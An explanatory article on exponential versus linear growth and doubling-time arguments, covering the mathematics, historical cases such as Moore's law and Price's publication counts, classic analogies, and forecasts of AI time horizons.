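# Exponential and linear technological change: doubling-time arguments and why transformative change can look sudden

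## What doubling means and how it differs from linear growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, as compound interest does to money, while linear growth adds the same amount, as when a jar gets one coin a day. A quantity that keeps doubling can stay small for many periods and then become very large within a few more. Doubling-time arguments apply this pattern to technology. If a technology improves by a constant factor in each fixed period, the argument goes, it will seem negligible for a long time and then quickly pass some important threshold. The threshold is the level at which a consequence people care about begins, such as a machine matching a human at a task.

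Writers have applied doubling-time arguments to coal, scientific papers, transistors and artificial intelligence (AI). People who agree that something is doubling still disagree about what follows. Some think steady doubling is enough to bring sudden transformative change, meaning change in society or the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Others expect faster-than-exponential growth, an end to the doubling, or gradual change despite it.

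### Adding and multiplying

In *Exponential Growth*, the physicist Glashow (2020) compares two lists of numbers. One adds ten at each step: 1, 11, 21, 31, 41, 51. The other doubles: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The adding list is still ahead after five steps, but after ten it has reached only 101, while the doubling list has reached 1,024.

Write x₀ for the starting amount and t for the time elapsed. Then:

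Linear growth: x(t) = x₀ + ct

Exponential growth: x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

Here c is a fixed amount per year, g is the growth rate as a fraction of the current size, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The second formula describes a quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its current size (dx/dt = gx). A bacterial population with enough food and space grows this way because each bacterium divides. In linear growth, the rate of increase does not depend on the current size (dx/dt = c).

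The phrase "growth rate" causes confusion, as the blogger jerem (2020) points out, because economists use it to mean the percentage increase, g, while mathematicians often use it to mean the amount added per year, dx/dt. Under exponential growth the percentage stays constant while the amount added keeps rising, so "steady 3% growth" means adding more each year than the year before.

Exponential growth looks harmless at first because it is nearly linear. For growth rate g and time t, the formula expands into e^(gt) = 1 + gt + (gt)²/2 + …, and while gt is well below 1, the first two terms, which form a straight line, make up nearly all of the sum. After one doubling, a straight line drawn at the initial slope reaches 1.7 times the starting amount, fairly close to the true value of 2. After five doublings it reaches 4.5 times the starting amount instead of 32, and after ten, 7.9 times instead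 of 1,024.

### From growth rate to doubling time

The doubling time T is the time at which x(T) = 2x₀. Put that into the exponential formula and x₀ cancels, leaving e^(gT) = 2. Take the natural logarithm of both sides:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

Because x₀ has dropped out, the doubling time is the same wherever on the curve one starts. At a growth rate of 3% a year it comes to 23.1 years. (If the 3% is an annual increase, added once a year, the answer is 23.4; at low rates the difference hardly matters.)

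Growth is often easier to write in doublings, as x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. With T in months, the growth factor over a year is 2^(12/T). Conversely, a yearly growth factor F gives a doubling time in months of T = 12 · ln 2 / ln F.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 100,000 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 380 times |
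| 9 months | 2.5 times | 100 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 32 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 10 years | 1.07 times | 1.4 times |

If two quantities start at the same level and one doubles every seven months while the other doubles every nine, the first will be nearly four times as large after five years. The times they take to reach a given level differ by a smaller factor. A quantity with doubling time T and starting level x₀ reaches level L after T · log₂(L/x₀), so growing a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings, takes 70 months in one case and 90 in the other. If the level that matters is twice as high as expected, the quantity reaches it one doubling time later. A large error in the threshold therefore causes only a small error in the forecast date, provided the doubling holds.

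### One series on two axes

Equal distances on a log scale represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as that from 1,000 to 2,000. Taking logarithms of the doubling formula gives log₂ x = log₂ x₀ + t/T, the equation of a straight line that climbs one unit per doubling time. University of Maryland's *What does exponential growth look like?* (2007), a teaching page for beginners, describes the curve as one that "unbends" itself.

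In 1965, for example, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year until 1975, when it would reach 65,000. The table rounds the series to powers of two and gives the height of each point on two charts, both 160 millimetres tall. The bottom edge of the log chart represents one component.

| Year | Components | Height, ordinary axis | Height, log scale |
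|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 64 | 0.2 mm | 60 mm |
| 1967 | 256 | 0.6 mm | 80 mm |
| 1969 | 1,024 | 2.5 mm | 100 mm |
| 1971 | 4,096 | 10 mm | 120 mm |
| 1973 | 16,384 | 40 mm | 140 mm |
| 1975 | 65,536 | 160 mm | 160 mm |

On the ordinary axis, the curve is barely distinguishable from the baseline for the first four years, and half of the total increase comes in the last year. On the log scale, the line rises by the same amount every year. Both charts are accurate. The ordinary one shows the number of components, which is what a buyer notices, and the log one shows whether the growth rate is constant.

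A log scale also shows when growth only seems exponential. The University of Maryland's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* gives the example of the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. They climb fast, but the factor from each number to the next falls from 4 to 2.25 and finally to 1.44. The line on a log scale therefore keeps getting flatter, whereas rising factors would make it steeper.

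### Why an exponential has no knee

People often speak of the "knee" of an exponential curve, the place where it stops being flat and shoots upward. No such place exists, and the proof is short. Move along the curve by any interval s:

x(t + s) = x₀ · 2^((t+s)/T) = 2^(s/T) · x(t)

A quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(s/T) over any period of length s, regardless of when the period starts. Any two stretches of the curve that cover the same length of time therefore differ only by a constant factor, which rescaling the vertical axis removes. If the doubling time has not changed, two people who chart the most recent ten years, a century apart, will draw the same curve with different numbers on the vertical axis.

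People still see a bend in that picture, and its position can be calculated. On a square chart covering ten doublings, the curve reaches a slope of 45 degrees at about 14% of its full height, 2.8 doubling times before the right-hand edge. The date of the bend therefore depends on which years the chart covers. With yearly doubling, it falls early in 1972 on a chart of 1965 to 1975 and early in 1982 on a chart of 1975 to 1985.

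The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in a book that technology turns explosive beyond the knee of the exponential curve. A 2005 blog post, *singularity is near*, criticized this idea by quoting the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had noticed that on almost any issue the knee seems to have occurred in the recent past, and that it moves forward five years if one waits five years and plots again. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, by the physicist Modis (2012), also rejects the knee, because an exponential curve is a straight line on a log plot and so has no bend.

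The blog post wrongly called exponentials "scale-free". A commenter, Keith Duggar, replied that they have a built-in scale, the time constant that sets how fast they grow. An exponential curve looks like a right angle on a chart covering twenty doublings, but like a straight line on a chart of the same size covering half a doubling. Two stretches of the curve have the same shape only if they cover the same number of doublings.

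In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly thought that the missing knee nearly defeated the idea of sudden change. He was criticizing Kurzweil's "singularity", a coming period of technical change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. Kelly used charts by Philip Winston in which progress looks vertical thirty years ahead. If the chart is extended by another ten years, the point that looked vertical falls on the flat part of the curve. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom that appears at whatever date the chart ends.

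In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded the geometric point but kept his conclusion. He used the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million in the same time. The curve was identical, but the consequences were far larger. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Kelly wrote. The consequences changed because the network passed a threshold, the number of connected computers at which ordinary people have a reason to join, and nobody can read that number off the bend in a chart.

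### Curves that begin alike

An S-curve is easy to mistake for an exponential because it starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In its standard form, the logistic curve, growth depends on both the current amount and how far it is from the ceiling. Growth per period rises until the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then falls.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. One doubling might take twelve months, the next eleven, and the one after that ten. The best-known case is hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date, though other faster-than-exponential curves never do.

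One equation describes several of these kinds of growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI that helps to build better AI, Ord (2026) writes it as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is a measure of capability, k is a constant and r sets how strongly the growth rate depends on current capability. Growth is linear when r = 0, quadratic (like the square numbers) when r = ½, exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. The S-curve needs an extra term that starts tiny and later slows growth.

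On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line. Linear growth rises more and more slowly, because each fixed addition is a smaller share of a larger total. An S-curve follows the straight line for a while and then levels off at a ceiling, and faster-than-exponential growth curves upward.

An S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential in its early stages. For example, an S-curve that starts at 1, doubles once per period at first, and has a ceiling of 100 reaches 7.5 after three periods. A pure exponential would reach 8, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. After ten periods, the S-curve reaches 91 and the exponential reaches 1,024.

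Hyperbolic growth, like exponential growth, can misleadingly look sudden on an ordinary axis. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) magnifies the part of a hyperbolic curve where growth seems to explode and shows that the rise is gradual. A curve without a sharp starting point is therefore not necessarily exponential. Telling the two apart requires checking the doubling times, which stay constant in exponential growth and shorten in hyperbolic growth.

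### How the idea came to technology

The American historian Henry Adams made an early doubling-time argument in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904). He measured progress by the world's coal output, which he estimated had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He used ocean steamers as a check. A traveller in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and Adams halved that figure seven times, once per decade, to get 234 horsepower for 1835. He called this accurate enough for his purposes, but he gave no record of an actual ship to compare it with.

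He guessed that the doubling time in the eighteenth century was 25 or 50 years, which would make the longer trend faster than exponential. He was sure the acceleration would continue, and predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. But he also allowed that the human mind might behave "like a vegetable" and reach its limits of growth.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, replaced the guesses with counts. Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, added up the papers listed in *Physics Abstracts* since 1900 and found very regular exponential growth between the wars, with a doubling time of ten or eleven years. At such a pace, he noted, the whole of earlier work could be redone in about sixteen years at the current rate of publication. (That is 1/g, or the doubling time divided by 0.693.)

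In Price's other case, the number of papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew linearly. Price suggested that the research front had moved elsewhere, so the field stopped drawing in new people and a constant number of workers produced papers at a constant rate. A specialised field could therefore stop growing exponentially while science as a whole continued to do so.

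By 1965, in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price had extended the pattern over nearly 300 years, with a doubling every 10 to 15 years and total growth of a little under a millionfold. A millionfold is about twenty doublings, so the average doubling time must be about 15 years, the slow end of his range. He also saw the United States, the Soviet Union and parts of Europe falling below the trend from about 1950. Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield stress in their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* that the levelling-off interested him more than the exponential growth did.

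The 1965 forecast in the table above, from Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was about cost. Packing more components onto a chip makes each component cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the saving disappears. Moore tracked the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling yearly, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years. EEJournal notes that he was working from five data points, drawn on a log scale.

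The decade brought nine doublings instead of the ten Moore had forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so his forecast of thousandfold growth was too high by a factor of two. The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that Moore slowed his forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years. That revision cut the growth expected in a decade from 1,024 times to 32 times.

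In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) turned these trends into a general law. He contrasted an "intuitive linear" view, in which people assume that progress will continue at its present pace, with a "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself grows. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one levels off, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

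Kurzweil put the doubling time for the rate of progress at about a decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would contain some 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and that the first hundred years of that progress would take 25 years. Both figures fit a calculation in which the rate doubles at the start of each decade and then holds steady. Ten years at double the original rate, ten at four times and five at eight times make exactly 100 years of progress. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the century contains about 15,000 years of progress, and the first hundred take nearly 30 years. Kurzweil also believed that the doubling time was shrinking, which would raise the century's total.

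Kurzweil's argument is weaker in its choice of unit, because a year of progress is hard to measure, whereas Adams, Price and Moore could count tons, papers and components. His case is stronger for internet hosts, which can be counted. He plotted their number on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. The internet seemed to appear suddenly in the mid-1990s on the linear chart, but he argued that anyone looking at the logarithmic one could have seen it coming years earlier.

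## The case that steady doubling leads to a sudden arrival

Kurzweil's account of the internet is one case of a general argument about technology:

1. Some measure of the technology doubles in each fixed period.
2. The consequence people care about begins at a threshold. Below it, the technology changes little in their lives.
3. Observers notice absolute amounts and extend recent change in a straight line.
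4. The technology therefore reaches the threshold much sooner than observers expect, and the arrival surprises them.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to calculate an arrival date. Premise 3 is a claim about people. Someone can accept the date but doubt that it will surprise anyone who has seen the chart.

### How its defenders put it

Kurzweil attributed the "intuitive linear view" to memory. He argued that recent experience dominates what people remember, so even experts who have lived through accelerating change assume the latest pace will continue for the next ten or hundred years. His example was the Human Genome Project. Early critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the scanning speed of the day, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

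Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, applied the argument to current AI in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He compared the public's view of AI with reactions to the coronavirus in early 2020, when infections were already doubling but most commentators still treated a pandemic as a remote possibility. He wrote that people see AI make mistakes when it writes programs and conclude that it will never program at a human level, although AI writing programs at all was science fiction a few years earlier.

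Schrittwieser relied on a trend from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Schrittwieser extrapolated this trend and predicted that models would work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was about 12 hours, so the horizon passed eight hours before his date. Whether his prediction came true is less clear, because a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and an AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily work unattended for eight hours.

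Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, accepts that progress is exponential but draws a calmer conclusion. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. An exponential looks this way from every point on it. If today's level is 1, the next five doublings will add 31, while the last five added only 0.97. Altman expects people living through the change to find it impressive but manageable, because each wonder soon becomes routine.

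*The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman, objects that he is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. The criticism seems fair as far as the curve is concerned, because a smooth approach to a threshold gives no information about whether life beyond it will be good.

### When the technology reaches the threshold

Setting the doubling formula, x₀ · 2^(t/T), equal to the threshold L and solving for t gives the arrival time, where x₀ is the present level and T the doubling time:

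t = T · log₂(L/x₀)

A technology at 1% of the threshold needs about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100) to reach it. With a doubling time of seven months, that takes just under four years, and the technology goes from 50% to 100% of the threshold in the last seven months.

The earlier growth takes longer and is much less visible. Going from a millionth of the threshold to 1% takes 13.3 doublings, exactly twice as many as going from 1% to the threshold itself. Someone who has followed the technology since it was at a millionth will therefore have waited two-thirds of the total time to see it reach 1%.

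*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how AI agents change the software business, applies this calculation to time horizons. Its thresholds are a skilled worker's day (8 hours), week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours). Going from a day to a week takes 2.3 doublings, from a week to a month 2.1, and from a month to a year 3.6. At seven months per doubling, those steps take 16, 14 and 25 months, so an AI that has just reached a day-long horizon would reach a year-long one in a little under five years. The paper describes its dates as an extrapolation that holds if the fitted trend continues, and warns against reading them as a forecast of when AI will replace products.

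### What a straight-line forecaster expects

Now take an observer who knows the present level and the present rate of increase exactly, but extends them in a straight line. The observer expects to reach the threshold when x₀(1 + t · ln 2/T) = L, which gives

t = T · (L/x₀ − 1) / ln 2

The table compares this forecast with the true waiting time, for a technology that doubles every seven months.

| Present level, as a share of the threshold | Doublings left | True time left | Straight-line forecast |
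|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 3.9 years | 83 years |
| 5% | 4.3 | 2.5 years | 16 years |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.9 years | 7.6 years |
| 25% | 2 | 14 months | 30 months |
| 50% | 1 | 7 months | 10 months |

The forecast is badly wrong at 1% but nearly right at 50%. Less than two years after predicting an 83-year wait, the same observer, using the same method, predicts a wait of under eight years. To the observer it must seem that everything has changed, although the technology has only kept doubling at the same rate, a little over three times in that period.

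Chess is a rough historical example. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil recalls that the world champion Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Kurzweil attributes the change to computer power doubling every year. Five doublings multiply computer power by 32, while a straight line at the 1992 slope multiplies it by about 4.5. Repeating the previous year's gain, which is closer to what Kurzweil thinks people do, multiplies it by only 3.5. The example assumes that playing strength depended mainly on computer power, and it leaves out improvements in the programs.

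The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls repeatedly underestimating AI in this way "exponential blindness". If the blindness is general, it should also affect investment. A column in TCS Daily (2005) argued that investors who think linearly would keep underestimating the economy's long-term growth and keep being surprised by company profits. It suggested that this might explain part of the equity premium, the extra return that shares have earned over safer investments. The premium is weak evidence for premise 3, since investors also demand a higher return for bearing risk. But looking at investment does make the premise easier to test, because anyone who sees an exponential trend that others miss can profit from it.

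### Why a large error becomes a short delay

The best feature of the argument is how well it tolerates mistakes about the threshold. Suppose the true threshold is k times higher than people thought. The arrival time becomes

T · log₂(kL/x₀) = T · log₂(L/x₀) + T · log₂ k

The first term is the original forecast, and the second is the delay, which depends only on the doubling time and the size of the error. Overestimating the present level by a factor of k causes the same delay. If a task turns out to be ten times harder than people thought, the arrival comes 3.3 doubling times later, whether the original forecast was two years or twenty.

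| Error in the threshold | Doublings of delay | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each | At 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 4 months | 7 months | 2 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1 year | 1.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 2 years | 3.9 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 3 years | 5.8 years | 20 years |

Under linear growth from a low base, a threshold ten times higher takes about ten times as long to reach, so a two-year forecast becomes a twenty-year one. Under steady doubling, a critic who shows that a forecast has the difficulty wrong by a factor of ten has found a serious mistake, but correcting it moves the date by only a year or two. Critics and defenders of doubling-time arguments often misunderstand each other for this reason.

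The price of AI fits the fastest column. Altman wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, or halves every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company that needs AI to be ten times cheaper than it first thought would have to wait one more year. Altman contrasted this with Moore's law, which he put at a doubling every 18 months. At that pace, the company would have to wait about five more years.

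Kurzweil used the rule in 2001 to defend his dates for computers that match the human brain. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy this much computing in about 2023. His estimate of the brain could easily have been wrong by a large factor. But he calculated that an error of a factor of 100 would shift the date by about six years at the 2001 rate of progress, and by less later on, because he expected doubling times to shrink.

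METR makes the same point about time horizons, noting that if its measurements are wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date changes by only about two years. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains that such an error is plausible because tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If the researchers happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would come out too long. This error would move the whole line up on a log scale without changing its slope, so the researchers trust the slope more than any single model's horizon.

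Several objections to time horizons turn into delays in this way:

- **The success rate is too low.** A 50% chance of success is not enough for most work. Ord calculates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI can do with 80% success in 14 months what it does with 50% success now, which is two doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which makes the delay 14 to 18 months.
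- **The humans were newcomers.** On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. If AI has to match the maintainers, and the same ratio holds everywhere, the delay is 16 to 29 months.
- **The measurements are noisy.** In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, with larger errors for newer models. A factor of two is one doubling, or seven months either way.

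A forecaster who accepts all three objections in full, and takes the unfavourable end of each range, would add about four and a half years in total to the forecast. That is a large correction to a forecast of three years, but a small one for anyone who expected the change to take a century.

### When the rule fails

The rule holds only if the error stays the same size as the technology improves. Suppose instead that a test overstates AI's usefulness by a factor that doubles every 14 months, while the test score doubles every seven. True usefulness then doubles only every 14 months, so each remaining stage takes twice as long as forecast, and adding a fixed delay can't correct the forecast.

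Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The benchmark's time estimates assume a programmer who already knows the code. They underestimated contractors' actual times most on the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth look too fast.

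A similar problem could affect long tasks, where forecasts matter most. For its January 2026 revision of the measure, METR (2026) timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. If those estimates are off by a larger factor for long tasks than for short ones, the slope of the trend will be wrong as well as its level.

Even with perfect timings, multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten. If an AI's underlying skill improved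 at a steady rate, its horizon would grow quickly through the easier range and then more slowly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their result weakens the reason for expecting every future tenfold step to take the same time.

This weakness is more serious in Kurzweil's forecast about the brain. He conceded that hardware as powerful as a brain is necessary for human-level intelligence but not sufficient, because the software matters too. If the software is missing, no fixed multiple of computing power can replace it, and a computer can pass the hardware threshold without reaching human-level intelligence.

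The rule can also fail if the doubling time changes. This affects every remaining doubling, so the error grows with the distance to the threshold. METR's forecast for month-long tasks moved about 2.5 years earlier when its researchers fitted the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025. That is more than the two years a tenfold measurement error would cause. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and from whether the results carry over to real work.

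Rounding the doubling time matters for the same reason. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog essay that also compares AI with the early pandemic, assumes that the time horizon doubles twice a year and concludes that it will grow a millionfold in a decade. With a doubling time of seven months, it would grow about 145,000-fold, so rounding seven months down to six made the answer about seven times larger. The essay admits that AI progress could level off, and that the case for continued doubling is weaker for AI than it was for the virus. If growth levels off too early, the time horizon will never reach the threshold.

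AI that improves faster than the trend can also surprise people who reason in doublings. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that started from the historical doubling time, allowed for some acceleration, and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five. At seven months per doubling, that increase should have taken almost nine months.

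### Three meanings of "sudden"

Much of the disagreement over sudden arrival comes from people using "sudden" to mean either a jump in the trend, a fast crossing of a threshold, or a surprise to observers.

In a jump, a technology gains in one step what the trend would have delivered over several doublings, which breaks the line on a log scale. Steady doubling rules out jumps by definition. Kurzweil likewise wrote that growth rates in his singularity remain finite, and that history appears to break only from the limited viewpoint of people at the time. Jumps are hard to identify in real data. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20, so the step from five hours to 12 may not be a jump.

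A crossing is fast if the technology goes from nearly useless for some purpose to good enough before people have time to respond. Steady doubling can produce a fast crossing, but only if the doubling time is short. Going from 10% of a threshold to 100% always takes about 3.3 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, that is less than two years. If each takes ten years, as Henry Adams estimated for coal, it is 33 years, which gives people much longer to respond.

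Different kinds of work also have different thresholds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold range is ten doublings, or nearly six years at seven months each. AI could therefore cross the threshold quickly in each occupation but take nearly six years to cross it in all of them.

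Whether a technology surprises people depends on what they expected, so even steady progress can surprise them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and needed another decade of work. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. 80,000 Hours had described such swings in opinion as noise around a technology that was getting a little more useful every month. That description fits a forecaster who expects linear progress and whose predictions fail even though the trend hasn't changed. But Karpathy was judging new products, and a sudden jump in their ability would have changed his mind just as quickly.

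## The analogies used to explain doubling, and what each assumes

Most people learn about doubling-time arguments through stories, which make it easy to feel why doubling is surprising. The stories also assume conditions that a real technology may not meet, such as a known final size or a cause that keeps the doubling going.

### Grains on a chessboard

Glashow traces the chessboard legend to the Kurdish historian Ibn Khallikān, who described it in 1256. A mathematician, Sissa ibn Dahir, invents chess for King Shihram and asks for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Filling all 64 squares takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, or about 18 billion billion. They would weigh about 500 billion tons, a thousand times today's annual world harvest.

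In this version the king makes Sissa his senior adviser. Kurzweil gives two other endings, in which the emperor goes bankrupt or the inventor loses his head. No one delivers the rice in any of these endings. The full board would take about a thousand modern world harvests, which is about ten doublings from a single harvest, so filling the first 54 squares would use up a year's rice and the last ten could not be filled. The legend shows how large repeated doubling can make a quantity, but it is an awkward model for a technology that is supposed to keep doubling, because the rice runs out.

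Kurzweil (2000), in *The age of spiritual machines*, applied the chessboard story to computers. The first 32 squares hold about 4 billion grains, the crop of one large field, which an emperor can supply. He gets into trouble on the second half of the board. By Kurzweil's count, computers had doubled in speed and capacity about 32 times since the 1940s and so had just finished the first half. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), in *Race Against The Machine*, borrowed the phrase "second half of the chessboard" to explain why computers were starting to do work that experts had thought safe from automation. Their first examples from the second half were Google's driverless car, Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!*, and machine translation. They expected each further doubling to increase the number of jobs that computers affect.

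The halfway point means little for computing, because a chessboard has 64 squares but nobody knows how many times computing power can double. The count also depends on which machine goes on the first square. If Kurzweil had started from a device a thousand times weaker, computers would have been on square 42 instead of 32.

Each square of the chessboard takes one more grain than all the earlier squares together, as the physicist Albert Bartlett points out in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978). No square is special in this respect, just as an exponential curve has no knee. Bartlett used this to explain President Carter's 1977 remark that people had consumed more oil in the 1950s than in all earlier history, and again in the 1960s. The same is true of every decade of steady growth at 7% a year, because consumption then doubles in ten years, so the pattern doesn't make a decade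 exceptional.

### The lily pond and the bottle

A patch of lilies doubles every day and covers a pond in 30 days. When does it cover half? Many people say day 15, but the answer is day 29. The lilies cover only 3% of the pond on day 25 and 0.1% on day 20. The riddle's origin is unclear, though *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, helped spread it and called it a French riddle for children.

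Thirty doublings multiply the lily patch's area by about 1.07 billion. If the patch begins as one leaf of 100 square centimetres, the pond must cover nearly 11 square kilometres, which is much larger than the ordinary pond the analogy suggests.

Bartlett made the same point with bacteria in a lecture he first gave in 1969. A single bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, the population doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59 and only 3% full at 11:55, when Bartlett suggests few of the bacteria would see a problem. At 11:59 they find three more empty bottles. This quadruples their space, but they still fill it by 12:02. The example follows the rule from the previous section that a fourfold error in the threshold shifts the date by two doubling times.

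Bartlett applied the bottle to his home town of Boulder, Colorado. Someone had written to a newspaper that population growth was no problem because the valley had 15 times as much open land as developed land. That makes the valley one-sixteenth full, which corresponds to four minutes before noon. The comparison is correct, but the story gets much of its urgency from the one-minute doubling time. At 5% a year, a growth rate that Bartlett uses for Boulder elsewhere in the paper, one doubling takes 14 years and the valley fills in 56.

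Both stories also assume that growth continues at full speed until the last moment. Real lilies crowd each other and real bacteria run short of food, so their growth follows an S-curve. In the standard S-curve, the ratio of covered to open water doubles each day, so the covered area less than doubles. A half-covered pond is two-thirds covered the next day and four-fifths the day after, and it takes nearly a week to reach 99%. The early days are almost identical in the two versions, but the S-curve removes the last day's jump from half covered to fully covered, which is the point of the riddle.

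Bartlett's own subject shows the same problem. In the mid-1970s, he calculated that US coal would last 44 years if consumption kept growing steadily. The result surprised him so much that he redid the calculation by hand, and it was correct. But the country still had plenty of coal in 2020, because consumption had long since stopped growing. Bartlett had intended the figure as evidence that such growth couldn't continue, not as a forecast.

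The most important difference between these analogies and a technology is that a pond and a bottle have a known capacity, and anyone can see when they are full, so the storyteller can count backwards from the end. Someone watching a technology can count the doublings so far but usually has no agreed figure for how many remain, and may not be able to tell, even afterwards, when it reached the equivalent of a full pond.

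### Filling Lake Michigan

The journalist Kevin Drum compared doubling to filling Lake Michigan in a 2013 *Mother Jones* article, which the blog post *Between here and paradise* (2017) quotes at length. In his example, the lake is empty in 1940. Someone pours in one fluid ounce of water, then two ounces 18 months later, then four, and keeps doubling the amount every 18 months. After seventy years the lake is still almost empty, but fifteen years later it is full.

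The arithmetic is correct. The EPA's *Physical Features of the Great Lakes* gives the lake a volume of 1,180 cubic miles, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ fluid ounces, or 57.2 doublings of one ounce. The 58th pouring, in the middle of 2025, fills it. The depths given below assume a flat lake bed.

| Date | Water in the lake | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1 gallon | less than a trillionth of 1% |
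| 1970 | 16,000 gallons | about a billionth of 1% |
| 2000 | a film 1 mm deep | 0.001% |
| 2010 | 3 inches | 0.08% |
| 2020 | 30 feet | 11% |
| Early 2024 | 240 feet | 87% |
| Mid-2025 | 279 feet | full |

(Drum gives 40 feet for 2020, which is about what continuous pouring would produce.)

The full lake stands for a human brain. The blog post reports that the lake holds about as many ounces as the brain has neurons, but a brain has fewer than 100 billion neurons, and the lake holds some two million times as many ounces. *Your Brain = Lake Michigan* (Wood, 2013), a radio item based on an interview with Drum, says the ounces represent the brain's computing power, which fits much better. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is about an eighth of the number of ounces in the lake, so on his figure the water would have reached the brain's level in 2021 rather than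 2025.

Drum's best point is that many doublings can pass without visible progress. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes him as writing that computers had gone from a trillionth of a brain's power to a thousandth without seeming any closer to artificial intelligence, because even a thousandth of a brain is "a bit of a joke". That was a billionfold improvement, or thirty doublings, and only ten more were needed to match a brain's power.

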